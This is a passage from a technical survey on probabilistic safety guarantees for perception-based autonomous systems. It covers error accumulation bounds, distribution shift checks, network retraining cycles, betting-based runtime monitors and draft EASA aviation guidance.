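For $e = 0.01$ and $N = 30$, the bound is $1 - 0.99^{30} = 0.26$. If the model gives a failure probability of 0.05, the true value could be as high as 0.31. The error reaches the bound if every discrepancy causes a failure, for example if the model never fails and the real system fails with probability 0.01 at each step, so no smaller bound is valid for all systems.

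In many systems a single discrepancy does little harm. In the braking example, raising the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the collision probability from 0.0010 to 0.0013, while the bound allows an increase of 0.03. An interval MDP accounts for where the errors matter and usually gives a much tighter result. The simple bound is useful as a quick check before anyone has built such a model.

Because the bound $e$ must hold after every possible history, comparing average miss rates is not enough. In the earlier glare example, the average miss rate was exactly the model's 0.1, but the real rate after one miss was 0.356, so $e$ is at least 0.256.

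The bound also shows how accurate a perception model has to be if nothing is known about which errors matter. It limits the change in a 30-step failure probability to 0.001 only if $e$ is at most about 0.000033. If a network misses 10% of images, estimating its miss rate that precisely with 95% confidence takes around 300 million independent images for a single state. Collecting that much data is unrealistic, so engineers need a model that separates harmful errors from harmless ones.

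If several components have discrepancies $e_1, \dots, e_m$ at each step, their sum replaces $e$. Failure probability therefore accumulates across both components and steps. The confidence level falls with each additional set of test data, but not with the number of steps, because the same data support every step.

ScenicProver's contracts cover whole runs, so they already account for every step of a flight, but the risk of failure still accumulates across flights. If the drone completes each flight safely with probability 0.9981, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 flights is about 17%. If the flights are not independent, the union bound limits that chance to at most 19%.

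## Whether the contract still holds in a new environment

Test images measure a network's error rate under the conditions in which they were taken, so a contract based on them assumes that operating conditions resemble test conditions. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. A team that tested it on 10,000 bright images would get a 95% interval of about 0.907–0.918 for the bright-image rate. Adding a million more bright images would narrow this interval but would not make it apply in the dark.

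*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. A new controller changes how often the vehicle visits each state. A table with separate error rates for each state remains valid after this change, provided the rates are constant within each bin. New lighting, weather or cameras can change the error rates themselves, which makes the table wrong. Scarbro and Mangal use probability intervals as partial protection against changed rates, but the width of these intervals depends on the number of test images, not on how much the environment might change. Testing on more images therefore narrows the intervals and reduces the protection.

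### Comparing new error rates with the old intervals

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how well an interval model from one environment fits a new one. The model comes with a lower bound of $1-\beta$ on the probability of a safe run. To do this, they collect runs in the new environment and count, for each bin $s$, how often the network gave each of its $K$ possible estimates.

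The counts $n_1, \dots, n_K$ don't determine the new error rates exactly. Peper and colleagues describe the remaining uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole rows of error rates. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all rows as equally likely before any data arrive. The agreement for bin $s$ is the probability that the new row fits inside the old intervals:

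$$1-\gamma_s = \Pr\bigl[\ell(s,y) \le p_y \le u(s,y) \text{ for all } y\bigr], \qquad p \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(n_1+1, \dots, n_K+1).$$

They estimate it by drawing many rows at random and counting how many fit.

In the braking example, 10 misses in 100 images gave an interval of 0.049–0.176 for the miss rate. New data would lead to these values:

| New images | Misses | Probability that the new miss rate is in the old interval |
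|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

Agreement can be low because the environment has changed or because there is little new data. It is also low when the network has improved, as in the last row, even though the car is then safer. Agreement also depends on how narrow the old interval is. If the original test had used 1,000 images, with an interval of 0.082–0.120, agreement in the first row would be only 0.47.

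#### Confidence in the old environment, belief about the new one

If all the new rates lie inside the old intervals, the old safety limit applies in the new environment. This gives a second nested guarantee:

$$\Pr_{\text{rates given new data}}\bigl[\,\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\bigr] \;\ge\; 1-\gamma.$$

The outer probability differs in meaning from the confidence level in the first environment. The analysis of the first environment is frequentist, so the true rates are fixed and the data are random. The new environment is analysed with a Bayesian method that treats the data as fixed and the rates as uncertain, so $1-\gamma$ is a degree of belief about the new environment itself.

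A degree of belief is closer to what an operator wants to know, but it depends on the prior. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each estimate. In an example from the paper, a bin has 28 new observations spread over four of the 11 possible estimates, and the seven estimates that never occurred still receive 18% of the expected probability.

### The goal-reaching study

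The first test of the method uses a simulated agent that walks from one corner of a square towards a waypoint. It must come within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without touching the barricades behind it. The agent knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and sampled 200 estimates in each to build the model.

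They then simulated 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. Four were unchanged, and in the other ten a constant offset shifted the estimates. These are some of the results:

| Offset | Successful runs | Median agreement over tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The agreement separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the model's lower limit of 0.5837. They left out environments with offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them conclusively. At the smallest offset in the table, half of all runs fail, which an operator would notice without any statistics. The study doesn't show how the agreement changes when the success rate falls from 100% to, say, 90%.

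#### Tile size and inconsistent settings

A separate test varied the size of the tiles, with the intervals at 95% confidence:

| Tile width | Guaranteed success probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Smaller tiles make the model less pessimistic. According to the paper, they also lower the agreement, although it rises again in the last row. The 6% difference in tile size between widths of 0.8 and 0.75 does not easily explain the tenfold jump in the guarantee.

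The last row also conflicts with the rest of the study, which uses the same tile width. Elsewhere, the guaranteed success probability at 95% confidence ranges from 0.69 to 0.84, depending on the starting position, and the agreement without a shift is at least 0.65. The noise descriptions also conflict, with one passage giving a constant variance of 0.5 for the training data and another giving a range of 0.5 to 4.0 for what is described as the same setting. The tile-size test may have used different noise, but the paper doesn't report this. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the individual values are unreliable.

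### The mountain-car study

The second study uses the mountain car described earlier, with noise added to its vision network's input images. Peper and colleagues collected 100 estimates in each of 1,008 tiles. For validation, they recorded 50 more episodes with the same amount of image noise. As in the first study, lower values of $\delta$ widened the intervals, which raised the agreement and lowered the guaranteed probability of success. Peper and colleagues show images with more noise but report no validation on them, so this study does not test whether the method detects a shift in vision.

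The guarantee of 0.9991 also provides little information about perception. They report it for two starting states: position 0.2 with velocity 0.07, the highest the model allows, and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. The goal is at 0.45. With the standard equations of this benchmark, the car reaches the goal in four steps from the first state and three from the second even if the controller pushes it backwards every time, so no perception error could make it fail from either state.

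### What the second guarantee covers

The conclusion of the printed theorem about the new environment refers to the old system, but the proof concerns the new one, so this is probably a misprint. More seriously, the theorem requires the new rates to fit the old intervals in every bin, while the experiments report the median over bins. Peper and colleagues chose the median because bins with few data can have very low agreement. They describe the theorem as covering their most conservative method, which uses the minimum over bins.

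Even the minimum agreement is too optimistic. The method updates each bin separately, so if two bins each have an agreement of 0.9, the probability that both fit is 0.81. For 576 tiles to fit with probability 0.95, each would need an agreement of about 0.9999. The median is 0.78, so at least half of the tiles have that agreement or less. If the new runs visited only 100 tiles, the probability that all of them fit would be at most $0.78^{50}$, or about 0.000004. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing, even for an unchanged environment.

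The intervals have two gaps. Their confidence level covers the estimates within one bin but not all the bins together, which in the goal-reaching study allows around 29 of the 576 tiles to contain a wrong interval. The algorithm also creates intervals only for estimates that occurred in the test data. Gaussian noise gives every estimate some probability, so the true rates are outside the model wherever 200 samples missed a possible estimate. The paper does not explain how the agreement treats an estimate without an interval. Scarbro and Mangal avoid both gaps by dividing the permitted error among all pairs of state and estimate, including pairs with a count of zero.

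Despite these gaps, the median agreement is useful as a warning sign, but it is not the probability that the system is safe. Fitting every interval is sufficient for safety but far from necessary. In the unchanged environment, all the runs succeeded, so the safety limit of 0.5837 holds by a wide margin.

Engineers could also use the new data more directly, by building a fresh interval model with a frequentist guarantee for the new environment. In the goal-reaching study, building the model takes about two minutes and checking it takes 15 seconds. Or they could count successes, since 1,000 complete runs determine the success rate to within about four percentage points. Comparing old and new rates is most useful when the system can't yet run in the new environment and a human driver has to collect the images.

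### Retraining the network and replacing the controller

A system can also respond to a shift while it operates. SADeepDECS, the method of Fan and Lin, extends DeepDECS with a repair cycle for the robot that predicts collisions with another agent:

1. Every 1,250 moves, measure the network's accuracy on the latest 1,000 inputs.
2. If the accuracy is below 90%, or if safety or travel time violates its requirement, retrain the network on a mixture of old data and recent mistakes.
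3. If the new network reaches 80% accuracy on test data, compute a new confusion matrix.
4. Use PRISM to find the controller with the highest safety probability within the time limit.

A second copy of the software does this work, so the robot never has to stop.

Fan and Lin trained the initial network only on inputs close to a single point, which guarantees a severe shift. They then simulated about 150,000 moves with inputs from the whole range, and again with inputs that drifted over time:

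| | Accuracy | Safety | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range, with repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 s |
| Whole range, without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 s |
| Whole range, random guesses | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 s |
| Drifting inputs, with repair | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 s |
| Drifting inputs, without repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 s |
| Drifting inputs, random guesses | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 s |

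Only the repaired system meets the 90% safety requirement, and only on average. Without repair, the network is less safe than random guessing, even though it is more accurate, because the controller relies on its "clear" answers.

Accuracy is therefore an odd choice of trigger. In Fan and Lin's worked example, the initial network is 88% accurate, so it would trigger a repair before anything had changed. The example also keeps the share of agents on a collision course at 25%, although it is 52% in the data after the shift. With a 52% share, and counting only real collisions, the probability of a safe move falls to about 57%, compared with 79% if the share stays at 25%.

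The cycle also reacts slowly. If the environment changes right after a check, the robot completes 1,250 moves with the old controller. At the example's computed failure rate of 21%, that means about 265 failures. The method also requires knowing which predictions were wrong, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult on a road.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) needs no new labels. It assumes a larger perception error when the network's measured uncertainty rises, so the controller keeps a larger safety margin. Its assurance is empirical because the uncertainty is not guaranteed to rise whenever the error does. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also relies on empirical evidence, using input-output data to check that a network conforms to its perception contract.

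### Detecting a mismatch by betting against the model

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, developed a monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole period of operation, however long. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each new observation. The bets must be fair, meaning that the expected payoff per unit is at most 1 for every distribution the interval model allows. If the model is right, an alarm set to go off at 20 units has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off.

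Take the braking network with its interval of 0.049–0.176, and suppose glare raises the miss rate to 0.42. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 2.39 after a miss and by 0.70 after a detection. Even at the highest permitted miss rate, the expected payoff is

$$0.176 \times 2.39 + 0.824 \times 0.70 \approx 0.997.$$

Under glare, the logarithm of the money grows on average by $0.42 \ln 2.39 + 0.58 \ln 0.70 \approx 0.16$ per frame, so the alarm takes about $\ln 20 / 0.16 \approx 19$ frames. Detecting a smaller shift, to a miss rate of 0.25, would take about 175 frames with the best bet for that shift.

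The bets may depend on earlier observations, so the monitor can also detect errors that persist. If one miss follows another more often than the intervals allow, betting only after a miss yields a profit even when the average miss rate is correct.

In practice nobody knows the new rates in advance, so the monitor has to learn which bets make money. Kurečka and colleagues run 300 betting strategies in parallel and average their money. The strategies can share evidence between states. In one example, an agent walks along a row of 13 cells while an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. A monitor that learns each transition separately needs about 2,100 steps to detect the wind, while one that uses the cell's coordinates needs 350. Peper and colleagues check each tile separately, and they acknowledge that this too uses data inefficiently.

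The experiments covered 925 combinations of system and model. In all 148 combinations where the model was correct, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In the others, the new monitor missed 5.0% of the mismatches detected by an ideal monitor with access to the true probabilities, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. None of the systems contained a neural network.

Applying the method to a perception contract requires access to the true state, at least afterwards. A car could check its earlier perception outputs once it is close enough to an obstacle to detect it clearly. An alarm would show only that the model is wrong, which can happen even if the car has become safer.

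### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes how to monitor the conditions under which a safety proof holds. In its two case studies, a mountain car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, the proof assumes that the vehicle is in a suitable state and that its measurements match a model with limited noise. A separate monitor for each condition estimates the probability that it holds, given the observations so far. Multiplying the two estimates gives the system's confidence in the proof.

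The product is correct if the monitors are well calibrated and the conditions are independent once the combined confidence is known. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, its condition holds in 80% of the cases in which it outputs 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues call the independence assumption conservative unless the violations share a cause. But for conditions that must all hold, a shared cause makes the product too low, which is the safe direction, as in the earlier example of two sensors in fog. The product is too high if one condition tends to fail when the other holds.

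They measured the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safe runs. They also measured how often a safe run received a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 would be guessing:

| Monitor | Gap, car | Gap, underwater vehicle | Ranking, car | Ranking, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.111 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Measurements only | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
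| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Combining the monitors clearly helps for the car but hardly at all for the underwater vehicle. In both studies, the product overstated safety by about 18 percentage points at some confidence levels. This is within the proved limit on overconfidence, which is 25 points even with perfectly calibrated monitors. Calibration also requires data from the operating conditions, so a shift in those conditions can make both the monitors and the network wrong.

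### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation rules for such evidence are still in draft. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. EASA links the proposal to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A system that taxies an airplane on its own is more autonomous than these. EASA has since opened a consultation on draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and a higher level of automation.

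A central concept in certification guidance is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system may operate. It corresponds to the assumption in a contract. Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of flying only between 10 am and 2 pm. They summarise the guidance as requiring operators to supervise the environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution.

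Monitoring a system's operating conditions is easier than checking that its inputs follow the same distribution as the test data. A clock is enough to check the time of day, but not whether skid marks are as common on this taxiway as in the test images. Error rates can therefore change even when the system stays within its permitted hours, weather and altitude.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about its AI component. A contract with measured error rates could provide part of the link between a network's operating limits and its test results, if those limits include every condition that changes the rates.
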